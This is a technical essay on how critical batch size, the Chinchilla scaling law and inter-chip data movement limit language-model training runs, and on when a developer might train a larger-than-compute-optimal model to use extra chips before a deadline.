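# Training larger-than-compute-optimal models when batch size limits a training run

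## What does it mean for batch size to limit a training run?

To train a large language model, a program repeatedly runs text through it, compares its prediction of each next word or word fragment with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions slightly. The text processed between one adjustment and the next is called a batch. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but the adjustments have to happen in sequence because each starts from the numbers the previous one left. So the usual way to use more chips on a run is to enlarge the batch. This works well up to a point, which researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond it, the extra text improves each adjustment very little, and batch size limits the run.

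Suppose a developer has a deadline six months away and ten times as many chips as its batch can use efficiently. It could use the extra chips to process a still larger batch, which would save a little time but waste a lot of computation. It could also train a different model, or train a larger version of the same model, with more parameters, for the same six months on about the same text. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between model size and text, a developer would avoid the larger model, because a smaller one trained on more text would predict better for the same computation. But that rule is meant for developers who are short of computation, and this one has idle chips and a fixed deadline.

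### A small run in numbers

The adjustable numbers in a model are its parameters, and N stands for how many there are. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, D of them in all. Each token costs arithmetic twice over: a forward pass produces the prediction, and a backward pass works out how every parameter should change. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count two operations per parameter for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and twice as many for the backward pass. Training compute is therefore about

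C = 6 × N × D

floating-point operations, or FLOP. The shortcut is a good one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than a tenth. It applies to dense models, in which every parameter works on every token.

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, the amount that Hoffmann's team at DeepMind projected would make the best use of compute at that size, takes 6 × 10^9 × 20.2 × 10^9, or 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP. With a batch B of 500,000 tokens, the run takes S = D / B = 40,400 steps. Each step updates the parameters once and takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP. On ten chips that each sustain 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second (an assumed rate), a step lasts one second and the run a little over eleven hours.

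A hundred chips would bring that down to 67 minutes if they worked equally well, with each chip processing 5,000 tokens per step. Ten thousand chips would have only 50 tokens each. They would spend much of their time moving data, and their utilization, the share of their peak arithmetic that the run uses, would fall sharply. Making the batch a hundred times larger would give each chip 5,000 tokens again.

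### What a larger batch buys

A larger batch is useful if the run reaches the same loss in fewer steps. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 2.53, for instance, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8%.

Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which to shift the parameters so that the loss falls fastest. The batch supplies only an estimate of it, much as a poll supplies only an estimate of public opinion. When the batch is tiny the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the next step almost twice as useful. When the batch is huge, two different batches would point in nearly the same direction anyway, and doubling it changes next to nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical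 Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this intuition into a formula. With a well-chosen step size, the expected improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement that a perfect gradient would bring and B_noise is a measure of how large the gradient's noise is beside the gradient itself. A batch equal to B_noise gets half the best possible improvement. Averaging over a whole run gives a relation between the steps S and the tokens processed E (the same quantity as D) that it takes to reach a chosen loss:

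(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach that loss with any batch, however large, and E_min is the smallest number of tokens that could reach it with any number of steps. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min / S_min. Because E = B × S, the relation separates into two formulas that are easier to use:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

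| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Tokens, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Four times critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| Infinite | 1 | infinite |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts the steps by 37.5%, to 1.25 times the minimum, but uses 2.5 times as many tokens. The developer also needs four times as many chips to keep each step from taking longer, and the run is only 1.6 times as fast. Increasing the batch further, even to infinity, would remove at most 20% of the remaining steps. Below the critical size, increasing the batch saves more steps for fewer extra tokens. Moving from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size removes 60% of the steps and uses 60% more tokens.

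So a developer who already trains at the critical batch size can at most halve the number of steps, however large they make the batch. If 500,000 tokens were the critical size for the small run above, that run would need at least 20,200 steps to reach the same loss at any batch size. This is how batch size limits a run, and it is why the batch a hundred times larger would not be worth the extra compute.

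McCandlish and his colleagues ran experiments on eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained at a wide range of batch sizes and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each. The curve fitted most tasks well. The critical size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to, it seems, more than 10 million observations for Dota. Kaplan and colleagues then confirmed the relation for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and estimated that the ideal batch for their largest models was one to two million tokens by the end of training. They calculate the critical size from the loss a run has reached, whereas *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows later measurements and calculates it from the number of training tokens.

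Two papers from 2026 dispute the relation's prediction that a smaller batch always needs fewer tokens, with a batch of one needing the fewest. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that in practice with AdamW, a standard update method, the best batch size grows with the number of tokens available. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found something similar under a now common schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run. They trained five models of up to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first the smaller batches needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as the relation predicts, but later the curves crossed and the larger batches needed fewer. However, they used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas McCandlish's team tuned it for each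 one, so some of the crossing may come from a learning rate that suited the small batches badly.

Even if these objections are right, they apply to batches that are too small. A batch-limited developer has the opposite problem, and there the newer formulas agree with the old one. In the curve that Zhou and colleagues propose, the number of tokens required still rises steeply as the number of steps approaches a minimum. Schaipp replaces the token term of the usual loss formula with one term for the batch and another for the steps, and an infinite batch removes only the batch term. The newer formulas do change the exact exchange rate, so the table above is a guide to the shape of the trade, not a forecast for a particular modern run.

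### Splitting the batch and splitting the model

The two broad ways to spread a training run over many chips are data parallelism and model parallelism, and only data parallelism depends wholly on the batch. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The copies then combine their gradients over the network and all make the same update. In model parallelism, the chips hold different parts of a single copy. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) distinguishes three kinds: tensor parallelism, which splits the large matrices inside a layer; pipeline parallelism, which gives successive layers to successive groups of chips; and expert parallelism, which applies to models that send each token through only some of their parts.

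Pipeline parallelism also requires splitting the batch. Later layers have to wait for earlier ones, so the training program feeds the batch through in slices to keep every group busy. With P groups and m slices, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for a fraction (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m) of the time. With eight groups, eight slices would leave them idle 47% of the time; 56 slices would reduce that to 11%, but each slice would be a seventh of the size. Better schedules reduce or eliminate this idle time, but they also need many slices. Each chip also needs matrices that are large enough in every dimension to use it efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an Nvidia H100 multiplying square matrices needs them to be roughly 900 on a side before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

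A developer who can't usefully increase the batch size any further can therefore still add chips by splitting the model across them, and a larger model can be split further. How much quality the developer gives up by training a larger model depends on how the loss changes with parameters and tokens.

### The Chinchilla loss law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with a sum of three terms:

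loss = floor + a / N^α + d / D^β

The floor is the error that a perfect predictor would still make, since nobody can guess every next word of a text. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or tokens can remove. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after the model the team built to test it.

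*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the formula's coefficients against 245 of the original runs, reconstructed from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The coefficients fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. The token exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which shifts the token term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The software also produced error bars so narrow that, by the replicators' estimate, they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

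| | Floor | a | α | d | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The small run of 1 billion parameters and 20.2 billion tokens shows what is at stake. The refit and the unrounded original both give it a loss of 2.529. They differ in how they divide it up. In the refit, parameters account for 0.357 and tokens for 0.354 of the loss above the floor; in the original, parameters account for 0.360 and tokens for 0.476. Anyone who trusts the original would conclude that the run was starved of text. (The refit has its own uncertainty. The standard error on the coefficient d is 1,293, more than half its value, although the exponents are good to about 0.02.)

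### Why about 20 tokens per parameter

For a fixed amount of compute, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. To find it, substitute D = C / (6N) into the law, so that the loss depends on N alone, and look for the value of N at which its slope is zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra line by line. The result is a short condition:

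α × a / N^α = β × d / D^β

If N rises by 1%, D must fall by 1%. The parameter term then shrinks by about α% and the token term grows by about β%. This swap lowers the loss as long as the parameter term shrinks by more than the token term grows, and at the optimum the two changes are equal in size. With the refit coefficients, the left side is 0.124 and the right side 0.130 for the small run, so it is close to the optimum but would have done better with slightly more text and slightly fewer parameters.

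The condition also fixes the ratio of tokens to parameters, which varies with compute as C^((α − β)/(α + β)). In the refit the two exponents are nearly equal, so the ratio hardly changes. It is 23 tokens per parameter for the small run's compute and 18 for Chinchilla's, which is almost 5,000 times greater. This is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The exponents in the original fit are further apart, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it implies around 70 tokens per parameter for large runs. The DeepMind team instead gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20 to one, in line with the two other methods in their paper.

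A model is larger than optimal if it has more parameters and fewer tokens than this split, and over-trained if it has fewer parameters and more tokens. Developers often over-train on purpose because a small model costs less to run after training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-one rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers have also trained larger-than-optimal models, but mostly by accident. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting a tenfold increase in compute mainly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, barely one token per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed it with about the same compute and a quarter of the parameters.

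The law is less trustworthy for models that are too large on purpose than for balanced ones. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were strangely high. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, and nobody seems to know why they went wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the law describes the original DeepMind runs well but predicts worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. The law also adds the parameter and token terms as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law that couples them, and on one collection of runs the additive law's error was about three times as large when extrapolating to other model sizes (1.48 against 0.47). The additive law is a reasonable tool for a model a few times too large, but at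 one token per parameter or below it needs support from direct experiments.

### Effective compute, and what loss leaves out

The effective compute of a training run is the compute that a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss. Comparing it with the actual compute shows how much a run wastes through an imbalance between parameters and tokens. For example, DeepMind's Gopher used 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and the refit law gives it a reducible loss of 0.182. Reducible loss falls as C^−0.178 along the compute-optimal path, and a compute-optimal run would reach 0.182 with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On this calculation, Gopher's effective compute was half its actual compute. That gap is significant, but perhaps smaller than a reader might expect for a model trained on a twentieth of the recommended tokens per parameter.

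Effective compute as defined here resembles an older measure, the C_min of Kaplan and colleagues, which is the compute a model would have needed to reach its loss with a batch far below the critical size. C_min corrects for the compute wasted by a large batch, while effective compute corrects for the wrong division between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues chose their batch sizes by what they call "well-tested heuristics", and their Chinchilla law has no batch term. The law therefore counts every token at full value, which makes a run whose batch is well above critical look better than it is.

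Loss is also only a proxy for what a model can do, though models with lower loss are usually more capable. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a large collection of test texts, and it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. But it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, which were college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. In college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%, even though it predicted mathematical text better. All four pairs of scores lie between 32% and 43% on a test where guessing earns 25%, so chance may explain much of the reversal. Still, a larger-than-optimal model could be better at some tasks and worse at others than another model with the same effective compute.

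## How does a larger model put more chips to work?

Each step of a training run takes 6 × N × B operations. If the batch can't usefully grow, a developer can only add work to each step by raising N. In the earlier small run, ten chips finish a step in one second. With 10 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, a step has ten times as much work, and a hundred chips finish it in the same time. The run still takes 40,400 steps and a little over eleven hours. The developer has used ten times as many chips with the same batch size and the same 20.2 billion tokens, though the larger model has only two tokens per parameter.

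If N grows by a factor of k while B, S and T stay the same, compute also grows by a factor of k. That is enough arithmetic for k times as many chips, provided the developer can divide it into portions large enough to keep each chip busy.

### Dividing one step among the chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could get before data movement seriously lowered utilization. They simplified the transformer to a stack of layers with two large weight matrices each, since matrices like these account for most of the arithmetic. They then estimated the smallest portion of a step that a chip can process at full speed. This portion consists of a w-by-w piece of each matrix and u tokens to run through it.

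The network sets the minimum for w. For each slice, a chip does arithmetic in proportion to w² × u but exchanges numbers with the chips that hold neighbouring pieces in proportion to w × u. So the larger the piece, the more arithmetic the chip does for every number it receives. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its latest pair of models, applies the same reasoning to models that send each token through a few of many "experts". In the larger of the two models, an expert does 6,144 operations for every byte exchanged. This is twice the width of the expert's inner layer, so a wider expert could use a slower network.

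The minimum for u comes from the chip's memory. After each slice, the chip has to read the w² numbers in the running total of the gradient for its piece and write them back. More tokens per slice mean more arithmetic for the same amount of reading and writing.

For Nvidia's H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a node, a server with eight chips, which they treat as one very large chip because the network between nodes is the tightest bottleneck. From their inputs, a node can do 19,800 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to receive a single number from another node. After counting exactly how many numbers the nodes must exchange, they get a w of 26,400. Memory speed gives a u of 591 tokens.

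The rest is counting:

- Pipeline parallelism assigns each layer to its own group of chips.
- A layer has N / layers parameters in two equal matrices, so N / (2 × layers × w²) chips can share it.
- The best pipeline schedule needs about two slices per layer to avoid idle time. Each copy of the model therefore takes 2 × layers × u tokens per step, and the batch is large enough for B / (2 × layers × u) copies.

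Multiplying the three numbers gives the most chips that can work at close to full utilization:

chips = B × N / (4 × layers × w² × u)

Chip counts in real runs multiply in the same way, though the numbers are much smaller. To train the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon, the developers used 64 copies of the model, split each copy into eight groups of layers, and split each layer into eight pieces, for a total of 4,096 chips.

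Doubling the batch size doubles the number of chips a training run can use. Doubling the model's parameter count does the same if the extra parameters make the layers wider instead of adding more layers.

### The token cap

A training run needs 6 × N × D operations. If each chip performs R operations per second for the duration T, the chips supply chips × R × T. Setting the two equal and inserting the formula for the number of chips gives

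B × N × R × T / (4 × layers × w² × u) = 6 × N × D

N appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

D = B × R × T / (24 × layers × w² × u)

This is the token cap, the most tokens a run can process before its deadline at full utilization. It depends on the batch size, the duration, the chips and the number of layers, but not directly on the number of parameters.

N drops out because a larger model uses more chips in parallel, each doing the same amount of work. Each chip does 12 × w² × u operations on each slice, and a step has 2 × layers slices, so a step takes at least 24 × layers × w² × u / R seconds. The cap is the batch size times the number of steps of this length that fit into T.

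Erdil and Schneider-Joseph state this limit as the largest model that can be trained in time, because they assume that developers follow the Chinchilla rule and set D to 20N. Without that assumption, their equations limit D and leave N free.

Their H100 case has a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a duration of three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. The following figures are calculated from their inputs. A node rated at 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second takes 0.62 milliseconds for a slice and 0.125 seconds for a step of 200 slices. About 63 million steps fit into three months, so the run can process at most 253 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 12.6 trillion parameters. Training it takes 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, which matches their published limit of about 2 × 10^28. The run would use 307,000 nodes, or 2.5 million H100s.

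Suppose the developer has four times as many chips. A 12.6-trillion-parameter model can't use them efficiently with this batch, but a 50-trillion-parameter model can if it also has 100 layers. It would process the same 253 trillion tokens, or five per parameter, in the same three months on about 10 million H100s.

The cap is proportional to the batch and to the duration. It is more sensitive to network speed, because w shrinks as the network gets faster and the formula squares w. Halving the network speed would cut the cap to a quarter. Faster chips can lower the cap. An H100 node does about three times as much arithmetic per second as a node of the older A100 chips but receives only twice as many numbers per second, so its cap is 253 trillion tokens, compared with 294 trillion for the A100 node.

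These figures are approximate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their formula places the compute limit within an order of magnitude or two. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the token limit is uncertain by a factor of roughly three to ten. The estimates are also optimistic because they ignore chip failures. N cancels only if a layer is at least as large as one minimum piece, which takes about 140 billion parameters with 100 layers and H100 nodes. A smaller dense model doesn't need to be split between nodes in this way, and other bottlenecks set its limit.

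### What happens past the cap

A developer can go beyond 253 trillion tokens in three months by cutting the work into portions smaller than the minimum, which leaves the chips waiting for data some of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to be roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With ten times as many chips, each would do 46% to 56% as much work as before, and together they would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much. A developer at the cap who acquires ten times as many chips can therefore either process about five times as many tokens with the same model or train a model ten times larger on the same tokens.

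Because utilization declines gradually, the choice of cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. In a fuller simulation with several levels of memory and network, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the cutoff where utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, this happens at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, in agreement with the simple formula, and at 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models.

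Latency, the minimum time any operation takes, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices were. Sending a result over the network takes a similar time, and they allow 9 microseconds for the two together. Each training step passes forward and backward through every layer, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is enough time for 2.2 billion such steps, or about 9 × 10^15 tokens with 4-million-token batches. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run would take 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

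| Limit on the run | Shortest step | Token cap | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full utilization, H100 nodes | 125 ms | 253 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Full utilization, much faster network | 10.8 ms | 2,900 trillion | 146 trillion | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| Latency, at any utilization | 3.6 ms | 8,800 trillion | 438 trillion | 2.3 × 10^31 |

The middle row applies if the links between nodes are fast enough not to slow the run down. Latency then limits the efficient pipeline schedule, whose steps take three times as long as the shortest possible ones. At the latency limit, adding chips doesn't make a given model train faster. In practice, runs are far from this limit. One matrix multiplication in the Falcon run would have taken about a millisecond on an A100, more than a hundred times the 9 microseconds.

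The research institute Epoch AI estimated the latency limit separately, with different assumptions. Its researchers count four multiplications per layer instead of two, but allow up to nine months of training and a batch of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. They estimate a limit of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, so the two estimates roughly agree.

A wider model adds work without lengthening the chain of operations, so it also gets around the latency limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain account of the Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model, mentions the option of training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter so that the run needs fewer steps for its size. It says this would work but is implausible, because under the Chinchilla law such a run gains less capability per unit of compute.

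That objection is correct that the larger model turns compute into capability at a worse rate than a compute-optimal run with the same compute. But past the cap, the developer cannot finish the compute-optimal run efficiently before the deadline. The other options are to use a batch above the critical size, run the chips at low utilization, or leave the extra chips out of the run. These also turn compute into capability at a poor rate, and the larger model only has to do better than they do.

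### Does the cap bind today?

In the runs that developers have described publicly, a larger model doesn't put more chips to work. The assumption of 4-million-token batches already looks outdated. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) lists published batch sizes, including 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3 and up to 94.4 million for DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek trained the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* on 32 trillion tokens and the larger one on 33 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 13 billion. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens and raised the batch size to 134 million tokens during training.

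The table compares these runs with the token cap for their largest batch, calculated for H100 nodes, 100 layers and three months.

| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch | Token cap at that batch | Share of cap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 75.5 million | 4,800 trillion | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | 6,000 trillion | 0.6% |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 134 million | 8,500 trillion | 0.2% |

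The comparison is rough because all three models use experts and have much narrower layers than those Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered. Sparsity does cancel out of the cap, just as N does, if each token is routed to one expert per layer. The assumption of 100 layers is fairly close for models of this kind. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters in 78 main layers, and its predecessor had 92 layers and less than half the parameters. With 78 layers, the caps would be about 28% higher.

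Even a large error would not change the answer for these runs. At its largest batch size, the bigger DeepSeek model needs about 350,000 steps. At the shortest efficient step time of 0.125 seconds, the run would take half a day, or twelve days with a batch of only 4 million tokens. The number of available chips probably limited these developers, and with more chips they could have trained faster or on more text. The comparison excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they do not publish token counts or batch sizes for their largest models.

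A developer might also run out of text before the deadline. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The cap for a 4-million-token batch is about half the central figure, but the caps in the table are ten to seventeen times as high. Epoch AI also estimates that images, video and repeated passes over the same data would increase the supply to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. At the low end of that range, a run at recent batch sizes would use up the data long before the deadline. With D fixed, the developer could then use extra chips only by adding parameters, as at the token cap.

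Epoch AI expects training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 816 trillion tokens. On H100 nodes, it would need a batch of 13 million tokens to finish in three months, far smaller than the batches DeepSeek and Arcee already use. Batch size therefore seems unlikely to limit a training run this decade, unless the deadline is very short, the network is slow, or large batches turn out to be wasteful.

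The published batch sizes don't rule out the last possibility, because a developer may accept some waste to finish sooner. If batches above 4 million tokens brought little benefit, processing the 816 trillion tokens would take almost ten months, and Epoch AI notes that training runs rarely last more than six. In six months the developer could process 506 trillion tokens. To use the full 2 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, the developer would need a model with 66 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion, trained on fewer than eight tokens per parameter. If larger batches do remain useful as runs grow, the compute limit at 20 tokens per parameter rises with the square of the batch size.

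## Does the critical batch size depend on data, loss or model size?

The limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP assumes a batch of 4 million tokens. If the critical batch size grows as runs get bigger, the token cap grows too, but the effect of using a larger-than-optimal model depends on what causes that growth. If the critical batch size rises as the loss falls, a larger model would have a higher batch limit because it reaches a lower loss on the same text, and its developer could use some of the extra chips for a larger batch. If the critical batch size depends instead on the number of training tokens, enlarging the model does not change it.

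### The case for loss

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the critical size as a function of the loss L alone:

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 tokens / L^4.76

The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. The formula does not include model size, N, so a small model and a large one have the same critical batch size when they have the same loss. Model size matters only because larger models reach lower losses.

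The critical batch size may depend on loss because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum. If the loss is quadratic near the minimum, the squared gradient is proportional to the reducible loss, the height above that minimum. The gradient's noise stays roughly the same as the gradient shrinks, so the critical batch size rises. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue along these lines that the critical batch size varies inversely with the reducible loss.

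The two versions differ a great deal at large scale. Kaplan's formula uses the whole loss, including the floor. If the floor is 1.82, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, the critical batch size it predicts never exceeds 11.6 million tokens. The inverse law has no upper limit because it uses only the reducible loss, which can approach zero.

The bowl argument starts from loss, but it can end up supporting a dependence on data instead. For a given model, the bottom of the bowl is the lowest loss a model of that size could reach with unlimited text, which is floor + a / N^α. The height above it is the token term, d / D^β. On this reading, the critical batch size grows as D^β, or about D^0.37 with the refit coefficients, and does not depend on N.

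### The case for data

Separating the explanations requires changing N and D one at a time. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each with batches of up to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens and counted the steps it took to reach a target loss. They define the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. This is stricter than McCandlish's definition, which allows twice the minimum number of tokens.

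Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a researcher has to fix the length of the run in advance. That is awkward when the experiment is supposed to measure that length. Zhang's team instead held the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so they could continue each run until it reached the target.

They made three comparisons:

- With about 20 tokens per parameter throughout, the critical size grew as N^0.47. It rose from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.
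- With N fixed at 302 million and D between 0.28 and 4 times the compute-optimal amount, it grew as D^0.47.
- With D fixed at 3.07 billion tokens and N rising from 151 million to 1.2 billion, it grew only as N^0.087. Eight times the parameters raised it by about 20%.

The third comparison matters most here because, at 3.07 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter model had only 2.5 tokens per parameter, making it the kind of model a batch-limited developer might train. Its critical batch size was barely larger than that of a model an eighth of its size.

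The experiment has weaknesses. The models are small, and the team tuned most settings on the 151-million-parameter model and reused them for the others. If those settings worked less well for the larger models at big batch sizes, the measured effect of N would be too low.

A second group used a different method and found nearly the same exponent. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters at the chip company Cerebras. They kept the usual falling learning rate. For each batch size they trained a model on several amounts of text, fitted a curve to the final losses, and read off how many tokens that batch would need to reach a given loss. Then they fitted McCandlish's relation to the results. The critical size grew as D^0.46 in the small runs and roughly as D^0.5 when they included all the runs. (D here is the minimum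 number of tokens that can reach the loss, E_min in the earlier notation.)

The two laws predict similar critical batch sizes as well as similar slopes. For 100 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 2.6 million tokens, if D is in millions of tokens. Their appendix gives the unit as billions, but the forecasts there only work with millions. The small-run formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives 11.6 million by McCandlish's definition, which corresponds to 2.3 million at 20% waste. The gap is about an eighth, which is small given that the teams used different text, sequence lengths and schedules.

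Bergsma and colleagues also checked the law on their largest model. They trained it on 23 tokens per parameter with one batch size and on 30 with a batch twice as large, and the losses were nearly identical, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. From the extra tokens the larger batch needed, they estimated a critical size of 4,610 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The law fitted to small runs predicts about 4,250. An estimate from only two runs is uncertain, but the prediction could easily have been much further off. The main runs all had at least 20 tokens per parameter, so the study provides little direct evidence about larger-than-optimal models.

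### Why data might matter more than size

Zhang and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons, the first of which concerns width. As a suitably set up network gets wider, its whole learning curve approaches a limit, so two very wide networks trained on the same text with the same batch size and number of steps end up with almost the same loss. Since this holds at any batch size, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss at each batch size also approaches a limit, and so does the critical batch size.

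The second is a calculation for linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model. For a fixed amount of data, the error depends on the learning rate and batch size only through the ratio of the first to the second. A higher ratio makes the model converge faster but leaves more noise. With more data, the model has time to converge at a lower ratio, so the best ratio falls. Cutting the learning rate or enlarging the batch would lower the ratio, but enlarging the batch reaches the same error in fewer steps. The largest batch that doesn't increase the error therefore grows with the amount of data.

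In their formula it grows as

B_crit ∝ D^(1 − a / min(b, 2a + 1))

where a and b are new symbols that have nothing to do with the Chinchilla law. The number a describes how quickly the variation in the data dwindles from its main directions to its minor ones, and b describes how quickly the useful signal does. The formula applies when b is larger than a; otherwise the critical size stays at one example. Depending on the two numbers, the exponent can be anything from zero to just under two-thirds. So the theory gives a reason for growth with data but doesn't predict the measured 0.47.

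### How both views can describe the same runs

If researchers raise N and D together, loss and data move together too, and either can seem to be the cause. Bergsma and colleagues show this from the Chinchilla law. Hold the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and suppose that α and β are about equal. Both penalty terms then shrink at the same rate, and

loss = floor + constant / D^β

A power law in D is then also a power law in the reducible loss. With β = 0.37, growth as D^0.47 corresponds to the reducible loss to the power −1.3, which is not far from the inverse law. In their own measurements, no single power law in the loss fitted all the points. The points fell roughly along a separate line for each ratio, and likewise for each model size.

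The same problem affects rules based on compute. DeepSeek scaled the batch size of an early model as C^0.33, where C is training compute. For a model four times larger trained on the same text, that rule gives a batch 57% larger, while a rule based on data gives the same batch. Bergsma and colleagues find that compute, like loss, predicts the best batch size only at a fixed ratio of data to model size or at a fixed model size.

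We can compare the laws with Zhang and colleagues' three experiments by estimating the losses with the refitted Chinchilla law. The table shows the factor by which each law predicts the critical batch size should have grown, beside the growth in Zhang and colleagues' fits.

| Change | Zhang and colleagues' fits | Kaplan's loss law | Inverse of reducible loss | Inverse of token term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
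| N × 8, D fixed | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| D × 14, N fixed | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| N and D × 14 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

These calculations are rough because the text and tokens differ from those in the Chinchilla runs, but they show that the fixed-data test is less decisive than it looks. The inverse law predicts growth of 1.3 times there, close to the measured 1.2. It fails on the second row, where a model of fixed size trained on 14 times as much text. The critical batch size more than tripled, although the reducible loss fell by less than 40%. Kaplan's law predicts too much growth when the model is enlarged and too little when the amount of text is increased. The corrected bowl argument, in the last column, gets the pattern right but underestimates the growth.

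On this evidence, data is the better predictor, with at most a small role for model size.

### Measurements within a single run

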